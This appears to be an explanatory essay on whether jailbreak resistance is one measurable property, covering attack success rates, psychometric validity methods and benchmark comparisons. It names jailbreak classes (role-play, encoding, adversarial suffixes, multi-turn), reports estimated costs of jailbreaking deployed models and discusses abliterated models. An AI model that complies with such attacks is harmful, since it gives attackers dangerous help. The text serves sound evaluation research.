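# Is resistance to jailbreaking a single measurable property of a model?

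## What would make jailbreak resistance a single property?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers train them further to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or writing malicious software. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get the model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks set the request in a fictional scene, some encode it or translate it into a little-used language, some add a string of characters found by automated search, and some spread the request over a long conversation.

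Researchers, companies and public institutes test models against collections of jailbreaks and rank the models by the results. Such a ranking assumes that models have more or less jailbreak resistance and that different tests measure the same thing. People can trust thermometers in this way because a mercury thermometer and an electronic one will both read higher in the warmer of two rooms, but there is not yet the same reason to trust jailbreak tests. Resistance is what psychologists call a construct, a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. They have to infer it from a model's responses, which depend on many choices the testers make.

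### The parts of a resistance test

A test begins with a set of base prompts, which are plainly worded harmful requests that each represent one goal of an imagined attacker. The tester then applies an attack to each prompt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack as a transformation, a function that takes a base prompt and returns a changed one. They also allow a transformation that changes nothing, which shows how the model responds to the plain requests.

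The prompt goes to a model with a particular configuration, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), the limit on answer length, and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses each word. Some attacks change the configuration rather than the request. A judge then marks the response as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions.

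Finally, the tester needs a rule for combining attempts. A tester who has tried ten attacks on each goal, or drawn fifty responses to each prompt, must decide whether one success among them is enough. The result of the whole procedure is the attack success rate, or ASR. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the published figure is ordinarily the fraction of goals, or base prompts, for which the attacker succeeded under the tester's rule, rather than the fraction of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests.

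### Plain refusal and resistance under attack

Many tests cited in discussions of jailbreaking include no attack. They give the model undisguised harmful requests and count how often it declines, which measures plain refusal. Jailbreak resistance means that the model still withholds harmful help under attack, and a model may do well at one and badly at the other.

MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, builds this distinction into its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark v0.5. Testers first measure a system's baseline behavior with an ordinary, non-adversarial user, using 1,200 plain prompts in twelve hazard categories for text-only systems. Then they apply publicly known attacks and grade the new responses with the same evaluators. The main result is the "Resilience Gap", the share of non-violating responses at baseline minus the share under attack. MLCommons tested 39 models and found none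 that matched its baseline safety rating under attack.

This shows that attacks lower models' safety scores, but not whether plain refusal and resistance rank models differently, since all 39 models could have dropped and kept their order. The size of the drop is also different from the level of resistance. Suppose one model falls from 95% non-violating responses to 75%, and another from 70% to 60%. The second has the smaller drop but is still easier to jailbreak. Anyone who ranks models by "resilience" has to say whether they are ranking by the drop or by the score under attack.

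A model can also withhold harmful help without refusing. It can answer a request with safe general information and leave out the dangerous part, so the attacker gains nothing. Most jailbreak studies nonetheless treat safety and refusal as the same thing, a view that Chouldechova and colleagues describe as increasingly in doubt.

### The bare model and the deployed system

Operators of commercial chatbots usually add filters as well as a system prompt. Filters are separate programs that screen the user's message or the model's answer and can block either one. A test run through the public product measures the model, system prompt and filters together, while a test run on downloaded model weights measures the model alone. Two products could share one model and rank far apart because only one has a good filter, even though the filter doesn't make the model itself any harder to jailbreak.

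In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) drew on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and estimated that open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed systems. This comparison of attacks cannot show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the protections around them. For a related reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies report evaluations from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show a model's dangerous capabilities, and the later ones show whether the safeguards hold against an adversary.

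Smaller differences in set-up also matter. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a vendor's report, found that Grok 4.1 Fast's ASR under multi-turn attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points when testers switched on its reasoning mode and changed nothing else. This is only an illustration, from one model in one company's test, but a league table that lists "Grok 4.1 Fast" without the reasoning setting omits a detail that greatly changed the result here.

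### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is also using them to estimate what would happen in a wider population of patients. Statisticians call the quantity in the wider population the estimand. If the researchers had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, the estimands would differ, and no sample size would make the comparison valid.

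An ASR is an estimate in the same sense, and its estimand has three ingredients, which the authors together call a probabilistic threat model:

- A success criterion, written *s*, settles for every possible response whether it amounts to the undesirable behaviour. It is an ideal verdict, such as an expert panel applying a written policy might reach. The judge in the actual test is a stand-in for it, often a poor one.
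- A goal distribution, written *D*, describes the harmful requests that the claim is about and how often each kind occurs. The base prompts are a sample from it, or ought to be.
- The conditions, written *C*, cover what the attacker knows and may do: whether the attacker can build the attack on the target model itself or must transfer it from another, and what resources are available.

The rule for combining attempts then determines the exact quantity being estimated. In the simplest case, with one response per goal, it is the probability that a response to a goal drawn from *D* meets criterion *s* under conditions *C*. Other rules give different quantities, and papers have reported all of the following as "ASR".

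| Rule for combining attempts | Question that the number answers |
|---|---|
| One response per goal (one-shot) | How often does a single response succeed? |
| Best of K responses | For what share of goals does at least one of K responses succeed? |
| Best attack for each goal | For what share of goals does at least one attack in the set succeed? |
| Best single attack, new goals | How often does the most successful attack work on goals that played no part in building it? |
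| Best single attack, same goals | How often does the most successful attack work on the goals used to build it? |

The labels are no help, since two well-known jailbreak papers both write "Top-1" and mean different rows of this table.

The number of responses sampled per goal can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate (ASR). Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B-Chat, an open model from Meta. Their own method, which varies the model's sampling settings, reached an ASR of 0.89, while a rival method that searches for adversarial suffixes reached 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues noted from the description of the set-up that the suffix attack was given one response per goal. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. If a single response succeeds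 one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The two ASRs therefore measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show whether the new attack is stronger. How repeated attempts affect the ranking of models, rather than attacks, is a separate question.

The goal distribution causes problems that are harder to spot. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 base prompts intended to violate the usage policies of large providers, and reported that even without any attack between 31% and 52% of them "succeeded", depending on the model. One of the prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying would have clearly violated the policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven and not violated it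 for two. A model can therefore score lower on resistance for answering questions its makers don't forbid. Similarly, a higher ASR on hate speech than on crime need not mean that the model is weaker on hate speech, because nobody has matched the two sets of prompts for difficulty.

For a comparison to be meaningful, the paper therefore requires both conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each ASR is a sound measurement of its own estimand. Using the same test procedure for every model does not guarantee either. If a developer has trained one model on the benchmark's prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing in that model as in the others. A shared judge may also make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, which would make the comparison unfair.

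### Common cause, index or worst case

Even if two tests are sound and each has a clear estimand, it is unclear what it would mean for them to measure one property. In an invented example, model A withholds harmful help 95% of the time under role-play, 95% under encoded requests and 20% in long conversations, while model B withholds it 70% of the time under each. Both average 70%, but an attacker free to choose the method would much rather face A. The scores are also hard to explain by one underlying trait, because the model with more of it should lead on all three attacks, give or take some noise. "A single property" can thus refer to a common cause of the scores, an index built from them, or the worst score among them.

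The common-cause reading is the most ambitious. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, calls it a reflective model, because the items of the test reflect the construct. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who object to giving AI models tests that psychologists have calibrated on humans, set out the usual equation:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

For jailbreaks, Xᵢ is a model's score on test i, and ξ (xi) is its unobserved level of resistance. The loading λᵢ is how strongly resistance affects that score, αᵢ is a constant for the test, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If εᵢ and εⱼ are unrelated to each other and to ξ, the covariance of scores on tests i and j across models equals λᵢλⱼ times the variance of ξ. With positive loadings, scores on any two tests of resistance must therefore be positively correlated across models, but they should be uncorrelated among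 models with the same ξ.

The claim that jailbreak resistance is a single property should be able to fail a test. Sühr and colleagues insist on this, borrowing from the psychologist Paul Meehl the demand that a theory face "grave danger" from its tests. Two jailbreak benchmarks with the same base prompts and the same judge will probably agree to some extent whether or not a trait exists, so their agreement is weak evidence for one. A much riskier and more informative prediction is that scores agree when prompts, attack class and judge all differ, and that they agree more closely with one another than with scores for some other construct, such as general capability. The test must also have measurement invariance, which means that two models with equal resistance should have the same distribution of scores whichever developer they come from. If they do not, the test is flawed or the construct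 differs between developers' models.

Even strong correlations would not show their cause. It might be a mechanism inside the model that recognises harmful requests under any disguise. It might equally be the developer's budget, because a company that works hard on safety can patch a dozen separate weaknesses and raise all its scores together. Davies attributes the gains in the systems that the Institute tested to engineering investment, which fits the budget explanation at least as well as the mechanism one. The difference hardly matters for ranking today's models, but it matters a great deal for predicting how well a model will resist a new kind of attack, since a general mechanism might still work where patches for known weaknesses would not.

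An index measures a construct made up of parts that somebody has chosen, so using one requires no such claim about causes. Streiner (2003), in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, distinguishes questionnaires whose items are manifestations of a hypothetical construct, such as an anxiety inventory, from those whose items define the construct. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (2010), a guide to judging health questionnaires, gives the example of measuring stress by asking about job loss, a death in the family or divorce. A stress score that adds up these events is no worse if they don't correlate.

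The standard example is the Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar developed around 1950 for assessing newborn babies. In *The Apgar score and race*, Jackson (2025) calls it a formative index, the technical term for this type of measure. Staff give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and add them up one minute and five minutes after birth. A five-minute total of 7 to 10 is reassuring and one of 0 to 3 is low. Apgar first used the totals to compare methods of anaesthesia. In caesarean births, the babies averaged 8.0 when the mother had a spinal anaesthetic and 5.0 when she had a general one. The score later proved better than blood gas measurements at predicting infant deaths. According to Jackson, problems arose when people read it as a measurement of one underlying condition and used it to explain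 individual children's later intelligence and behaviour, a use the score did not support.

Low correlations between the parts would be strong evidence against a common cause, but they do not count against an index. High correlations suggest that some parts are redundant, as *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* explains. The same paper rules out using factor analysis or item response theory to judge an index, since both assume that the items have something in common. An index should be judged by whether its parts cover the phenomenon and whether its total correlates with outside criteria. For a jailbreak index, that would mean showing that it includes the attacks people use, justifying the weight given to each, and checking the total against, say, misuse after release or the time skilled attackers need to jailbreak the model.

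Such criteria can be hard to find. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* (Westgate and Gomez-Pomar, 2017) discusses the scores that hospitals use for newborns in opioid withdrawal. One common score weights convulsions, crying and mottled skin differently, and clinicians use the total to decide on treatment. Because no one can observe the true need for treatment, clinicians rely on experience and plausibility, they disagree, and modified versions multiply. Jailbreak testers have much the same problem, and they agree less about which signs to count.

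The worst-case reading judges a system by how it fares against the strongest available attack, not by an average, because an attacker needs only one way in. Whether a system can be jailbroken at all is nearly useless for ranking, since according to Davies the Institute's testers jailbroke every frontier system they examined. The effort required is more informative. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that works across many requests, that they estimated would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for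 less than $300. These results are for deployed systems with their safeguards in place, so they do not rank the underlying models.

The decisive evidence for a worst-case figure is the quality of the search for attacks. A successful attack proves that the system can be broken with that much time or money, but a failed search proves only that these testers, with these methods, found no easier attack. A later discovery can lower the figure. Correlations between attacks don't matter here, since a system that resists nineteen methods perfectly and falls to the twentieth has low worst-case resistance. One number also may not be enough. Davies reports that jailbreaks took about five hours of work for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and Grok's weakest domain in the FAR.AI test cost $24 to break. A single worst-case figure therefore describes only the least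 protected kind of harm, which may not be the kind that a regulator or customer cares about.

### How well do benchmark makers define what they measure?

It would help if benchmark makers said which of these readings they meant. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark papers in general handle such questions. For it, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or programming, and only 8.1% concern alignment, the category closest to this subject. The review is therefore evidence about how benchmarks are documented, and it doesn't show how any model responds to plain requests or to attacks.

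Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, including some of "harmlessness", so only about two in five articles had a widely accepted definition. Benchmark makers treated the phenomenon as a composite in 61.2% of cases and as a unified whole in 36.5%. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of a composite separately. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks for similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are somewhat imprecise because pairs of reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through these conferences, which is a real omission for jailbreaks.

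Vague definitions make disagreement between tests hard to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) observes that when two benchmarks for the same nominal concept correlate weakly, one or both may be invalid, or they may each be valid measures of different versions of the concept. Two refusal benchmarks could disagree because one has an inaccurate judge, or because one maker counts legal advice about drugs as harmful and the other does not. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the prompts and grading rules as well as the correlation.

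## How can correlations between scores test for a single property?

Agreement between tests of the same property is called convergent validity. Two jailbreak benchmarks can agree merely because they share a judge or a set of prompts, so testers also need discriminant validity, which means that tests of resistance agree more closely with one another than with tests of other properties.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

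The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out a way to check for both at once. They described every test as a "trait-method unit". It combines the trait that the tester wants to measure (their word for a construct) with a procedure that could serve just as well to measure other traits, and both affect the scores. To separate the two influences, a tester needs at least two traits and two methods, and must measure every trait by every method. The matrix is the table of correlations among all the resulting scores. Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in it:

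- Scores for the same trait from different methods correlate well above zero.
- Those correlations are higher than the ones between different traits from different methods.
- They are also higher than the ones between different traits from the same method.
- The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses.

Most of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske examined did badly, usually because scores for different traits correlated too strongly when measured by the same method. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and also took a word-association test of the same four traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child more than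 anything specific to courtesy or poise.

A study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists gave a better result. Staff rated each trainee's assertiveness, as did teammates who had lived with the trainees for six days and the trainees themselves. The correlations between pairs of these three sets of ratings were 0.71, 0.48 and 0.46. In a sample of five traits from the study, all three were higher than any correlation between assertiveness and another trait. Campbell and Fiske considered this typical of the best that personality ratings could then offer, so a construct can pass with correlations well below 1.

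### A worked example

A test can fail these checks even when the trait is real. Imagine two companies that each sell a kit for measuring jailbreak resistance and honesty. Each kit has its own style of prompt and its own judge, and uses them for both traits. Assume that resistance and honesty are unrelated across models, and put every score on a standard scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each score has three parts, all unrelated to one another:

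score = 0.6 × trait + 0.7 × method + error

The method term is what a particular model gains or loses from the kit's procedure, so it differs from model to model. A model might gain, for example, because its answers are short and the judge is lenient towards short answers. A judge that was equally harsh on every model would lower all the scores together and leave the correlations unchanged. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues, 2015), a study of errors in German employment records, gives the general form of this equation and the correlations that follow from it.

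Squaring the coefficients shows that the trait accounts for 0.36 of the variance and the method for 0.49, which leaves 0.15 for error. Two scores correlate only through the parts they share. Resistance scores from the two kits share the trait, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Resistance and honesty scores from one kit share the method, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A test and its repeat share both, so they correlate at 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, which is the reliability shown in brackets.

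| | Resistance, kit 1 | Honesty, kit 1 | Resistance, kit 2 | Honesty, kit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance, kit 1 | (0.85) | | | |
| Honesty, kit 1 | 0.49 | (0.85) | | |
| Resistance, kit 2 | 0.36 | 0 | (0.85) | |
| Honesty, kit 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.49 | (0.85) |

The kits fail because a resistance score correlates more strongly with an honesty score from the same kit (0.49) than with a resistance score from the other kit (0.36). Someone with only kit 1 could not discover this. Repeating the test would give a reliability of 0.85, which looks excellent, and the correlation of 0.49 would suggest that honest models are harder to jailbreak, although no such link exists.

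Now suppose both companies switch to similar judges, so that the method terms of the two kits correlate at 0.5. This adds 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.25, to every correlation between kits. The two resistance scores now correlate at about 0.61 instead of 0.36, although neither kit measures resistance any better. The correlation between different traits in different kits also rises, from 0 to about 0.25, so the gap is still 0.36. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske advised testers to look at how much the same-trait correlations exceed the others, not at their absolute size. A study that reports only the agreement between resistance benchmarks omits the figures needed for that comparison.

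A real trait can fail this test, as resistance does in this example even though both kits partly measure it. When two methods do not agree at all, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether both are inadequate, whether one measures something else, or whether the trait is "not a functional unity", so that each method measures a tendency specific to its own circumstances. Only the last explanation would mean that jailbreak resistance is not a single property.

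### Is an attack class a trait or a method?

A tester building a matrix for jailbreaks must first decide what counts as a trait. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, use harm categories such as fraud and privacy as traits and five safety benchmarks as methods. This design can test whether models' handling of fraud is distinct from their handling of privacy, but not whether jailbreak resistance is distinct from general capability. The researchers also applied no attacks, so the study concerns plain refusal.

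Attack classes could be treated as either methods or traits. A low correlation between resistance to role-play and resistance to encoded requests counts against a single property if the attacks are two methods of measuring it, but is a sign that the tests discriminate well if the two kinds of resistance are separate traits. Campbell and Fiske accepted that the choice depends on what the tester wants to know, and illustrated its effect with R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data on social intelligence. Three social intelligence subtests, based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. Different traits measured in different ways correlated at 0.29 to 0.40, so social intelligence failed as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same numbers, with comprehension and vocabulary as traits and social or abstract content as the method, comprehension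 and vocabulary showed some validity, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* and recommend analysing both sides of the matrix as potentially meaningful. This suits jailbreaks because a developer deciding what to fix needs to know about the attack class, even though it is a nuisance to someone who wants one overall score.

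Existing benchmarks rarely fit the design neatly, because nobody planned them to measure each construct with each method. Desai and colleagues therefore grouped their 56 benchmarks by the construct each is meant to measure and compared average correlations within and between groups. This is a reasonable adaptation, but benchmarks for the same construct can also share a method. If most refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge and most capability benchmarks use multiple choice, the refusal benchmarks could agree more with each other because they share a construct or because they share a method.

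Discriminant evidence is also always incomplete, however much data a tester collects. Agreement between two clearly different methods is enough to establish some convergence, according to Campbell and Fiske, but no study can show that a trait differs from every other trait. A tester who shows that resistance differs from honesty still has to show that it differs from capability and over-refusal.

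### Rank correlation and factor analysis

Studies that compare benchmarks usually rank the models on each one and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The formula ignores the scores themselves. Attacks might succeed 5% of the time on one benchmark and 60% on another, and ρ could still be 1, so a high value does not justify using the same pass mark on both.

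Factor analysis deals with many benchmarks together. It looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could produce the whole table of correlations. With k factors, the standardised score on benchmark i is

Xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + λᵢₖFₖ + εᵢ

where the loadings λ have the same meaning as in the common-cause equation. With a single factor, the correlation between any two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings, so with four benchmarks r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, apart from sampling error. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.6, benchmarks 3 and 4 also correlate at 0.6, and every other pair correlates at 0.2. The two products are 0.36 and 0.04, so one factor cannot explain the table even though every correlation in it is positive. A study with fewer than four benchmarks can't make this check.

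Real correlations never match the prediction exactly, so analysts measure how closely they fit. Both common measures of fit are based on a chi-square statistic, χ², which grows with the mismatch between the predicted and observed correlations. Analysts compare χ² with the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of quantities estimated from them. With one factor and eight benchmarks, there are 28 correlations and 8 loadings to estimate, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom.

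RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

N is the number of models under test, and the zeros mark a baseline in which no benchmarks correlate. If χ² is smaller than df, analysts set the difference to zero. RMSEA is the average misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the improvement over the baseline, where 1 is perfect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks, mostly of plain refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness. It cites the usual standards of an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95. It also uses parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in 95% of random datasets of the same size. These criteria can support different numbers of factors, as they did in that study, and an analyst then has to use judgment.

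Even a strong single factor needs interpretation. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. A general factor accounted for about 61% of the systematic variance, against a little over a fifth for the form of the question and a little over a tenth for the subject. The general factor might have been practical competence or, since every question was multiple-choice, familiarity with that format. Similarly, one large factor across jailbreak benchmarks could reflect resistance or a type of judge that they all use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names summarise the loadings and do not necessarily refer to validated constructs.

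### Item response theory

A benchmark score treats all prompts alike, but some prompts are harder to refuse than others and some separate models better. Item response theory models each response individually. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level on the trait, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination. A model whose level equals the prompt's difficulty has an even chance of responding safely. That chance rises with the model's level, and it rises more steeply for prompts with high discrimination. A model one unit above the prompt's difficulty responds safely 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

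Desai and colleagues tested for a single property in another way, using pairs of benchmarks and a simpler version of the statistical model in which all prompts have equal discrimination. They fitted it once with a single level per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate level for each benchmark, then checked which version better predicted responses they had held back from the fitting. If one level predicts about as well as two, the benchmarks may measure the same thing. If separate levels predict better, something distinguishes the benchmarks, though that may be a difference of method.

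The estimates need many test-takers, and there are far fewer AI models than people in a typical school examination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models. To check whether the estimates were stable, they split the models in half and picked the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, those prompts kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figure to 68%.

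### The generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory starts from the conditions of a test. A tester might have used other prompts or another judge, and the theory estimates how much the results would have changed. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the formula for AI systems graded by language-model judges. With one response to each prompt and one verdict from each judge, it comes to

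G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/P + V(model × judge)/J + V(rest)/(P × J)]

V stands for variance, P for the number of prompts and J for the number of judges. V(model) is the variance from stable differences between models. V(model × prompt) and V(model × judge) are large when models change places from one prompt or judge to another, and V(rest) covers everything else that can reorder them, including chance. G is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance in averaged scores that reflects stable differences between models. It leaves out a judge's general severity, which affects all models equally and so cannot change their order. Severity does matter when models are scored against a fixed pass mark, and the related dependability coefficient includes it.

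The answer depends on which conditions the tester wants to generalise over. In the kit example, a tester interested only in kit 1 can count the method's share as stable and report 0.85. A tester who wants a result that would hold with similar kits has to count that share as error and report 0.36.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the difference with simulated data about language models grading messages by learners of English. When one model graded the messages repeatedly with the same instructions, the grades agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.94. When Kishore counted the choice of grading model and of instructions as sources of error, G was 0.74.

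Kishore also built a flaw into the simulation: the grading models rewarded long messages more than human graders did. Averaging over four sets of instructions and three grading models raised G to 0.93, and the averaged grades agreed with the human ones by the usual standards. Neither check exposed the flaw, because all the grading models shared it and its effect therefore counted as a stable difference between messages. It appeared only when Kishore looked specifically at length. A high G is evidence that a resistance score will recur, but the score can do so while measuring something other than resistance.

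### Unreliable tests and small samples

Random error makes two tests look less alike than they are. The observed correlation is approximately

observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two benchmarks that measure exactly the same trait will correlate at only 0.7 if each has a reliability of 0.7. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this, if the reliability estimates are accurate. The correction doesn't remove method variance, so in the kit example it raises the correlation only from 0.36 to about 0.42 (0.36/0.85), even though both kits measure the same underlying resistance. A benchmark without a published reliability is hard to assess, because its low correlations may come from an unreliable test or from a different construct.

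Marsh and colleagues criticise the original matrix because it uses raw correlations, which mix measurement error with real differences, and offers no formal test of the criteria. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating correlations free of random error, and testing the comparisons statistically. They illustrate this approach with data from 18,047 school students, far more than the number of models available to jailbreak researchers.

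The usual approximation for a 95% interval converts the correlation to z = arctanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. With 13 models, as in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval from about −0.07 to 0.82, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very close one. With 50 models the interval is still 0.26 to 0.68. Testing the matrix for a single property requires more precision, because it means comparing correlations with one another. Telling 0.36 from 0.49 in the kit example would take more than 300 unrelated models if the tester relied on one pair of correlations, although averaging many pairs can help.

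Models are also usually related. Developers release several sizes and versions of a model with similar training, and other people fine-tune the open ones. Twelve models that consist of four originals and two close variants of each provide little more information than four. The formula above treats them as twelve independent models, so it gives an interval that is too narrow. A better method is to draw whole families of related models at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate the correlation, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Desai and colleagues do this for their 53 models, which belong to 31 families.

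Treating models from the same developer as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, with safety on harmful requests under jailbreak templates. The adjusted correlation across 19 models was 0.72. The usual formula, which assumes the models are unrelated, would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but resampling by developer gave 0.17 to 0.97. The two measures probably agree to some extent, but the data are consistent with anything from slight agreement to near-identity.

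### Ceilings, floors and the choice of models

A benchmark cannot rank models that all get nearly the same score. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the scoring protocol of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, marked 97.4% of responses to its own prompts as unsafe. They left that protocol out of their ranking comparisons because it hardly separated the models. The same problem arises when models refuse nearly every prompt. If a model refuses 98% of the time, its score on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so its place between models at 97% and 99% is largely chance. Correlations with such a benchmark will be low whatever it measures. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the middle one.

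The choice of models matters just as much. Testing only similar models lowers correlations and G because there are fewer real differences to detect. In a comparison of only ten frontier models, Anand found that differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. Those questions test the general quality of answers, not plain refusal or resistance to attack, but the arithmetic is the same for any construct.

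Adding extreme models has the opposite effect. For example, ten ordinary models might have completely unrelated scores on two benchmarks. If we add three models that someone has deliberately stripped of their safeguards, and they score four standard deviations worse on both benchmarks, the ordinary correlation rises from 0 to about 0.74. Ranking the models reduces the effect, but Spearman's ρ still averages about 0.54. Both correlations arise only because the altered models score worse than the ordinary ones on both benchmarks.

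Khan and Hadfield-Menell's set of 13 models also includes altered ones, three of them "abliterated" (edited to remove their tendency to refuse). Two of those three stayed among the four least safe under every combination of prompts and scoring protocol that the researchers compared, and Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest. The models in between changed rank much more, and one fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. Including altered models is legitimate if the purpose is to tell protected models from unprotected ones, but a buyer choosing between two ordinary models needs the correlation calculated without them. A study can easily report both correlations.

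### Correlation across models and mechanisms inside them

These methods compare models with one another, so a factor may not correspond to any component inside a model. Suppose developers with bigger budgets patch more weaknesses, each with a separate patch. A factor analysis may still find a single factor, even though damaging one model's defence against role-play would not change its resistance to encoded requests.

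Scores can also fail to correlate even if every model has a single mechanism that handles all attacks. If that mechanism worked equally well in every model, it would create no differences between their scores. Any remaining differences would come from chance or from details of the tests, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that resistance has many independent parts.

To find out whether one mechanism is responsible, researchers have to change something inside a model and see which behaviours change with it. Abliteration is one such change. Two of the abliterated models ranked as unsafe with every set of prompts, which is consistent with a common basis for plain refusal, although the third ranked at the bottom less consistently. A stronger test would compare each edited model with its original under several classes of attack.

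## Do benchmarks that claim to measure refusal rank models alike?

Desai and colleagues have made the broadest comparison, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Any two reasoning benchmarks, or any two knowledge benchmarks, mostly ranked the models alike, but two refusal benchmarks often did not. Nearly all the refusal benchmarks use undisguised harmful requests, so this is evidence about how models handle such requests and only marginally about how well they resist attacks.

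### How the comparison worked

The models range from Llama 2 to DeepSeek V4-flash, and the open ones have between half a billion and 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks test capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation). The other 39 test safety, and the researchers sorted them into refusal, over-refusal, safety detection (telling safe text from unsafe), ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

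Sorting the benchmarks took some judgement. For each one, the researchers identified the phrase stating what it measures, then grouped similar phrases. Where they could, they used the categories of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford. SORRY-Bench refers to "safety refusal", HarmBench describes a framework for automated red teaming, or simulated attack, and XSafety mentions 14 safety issues. The researchers put all three under refusal, so some of the disagreement within that group could come from the grouping itself.

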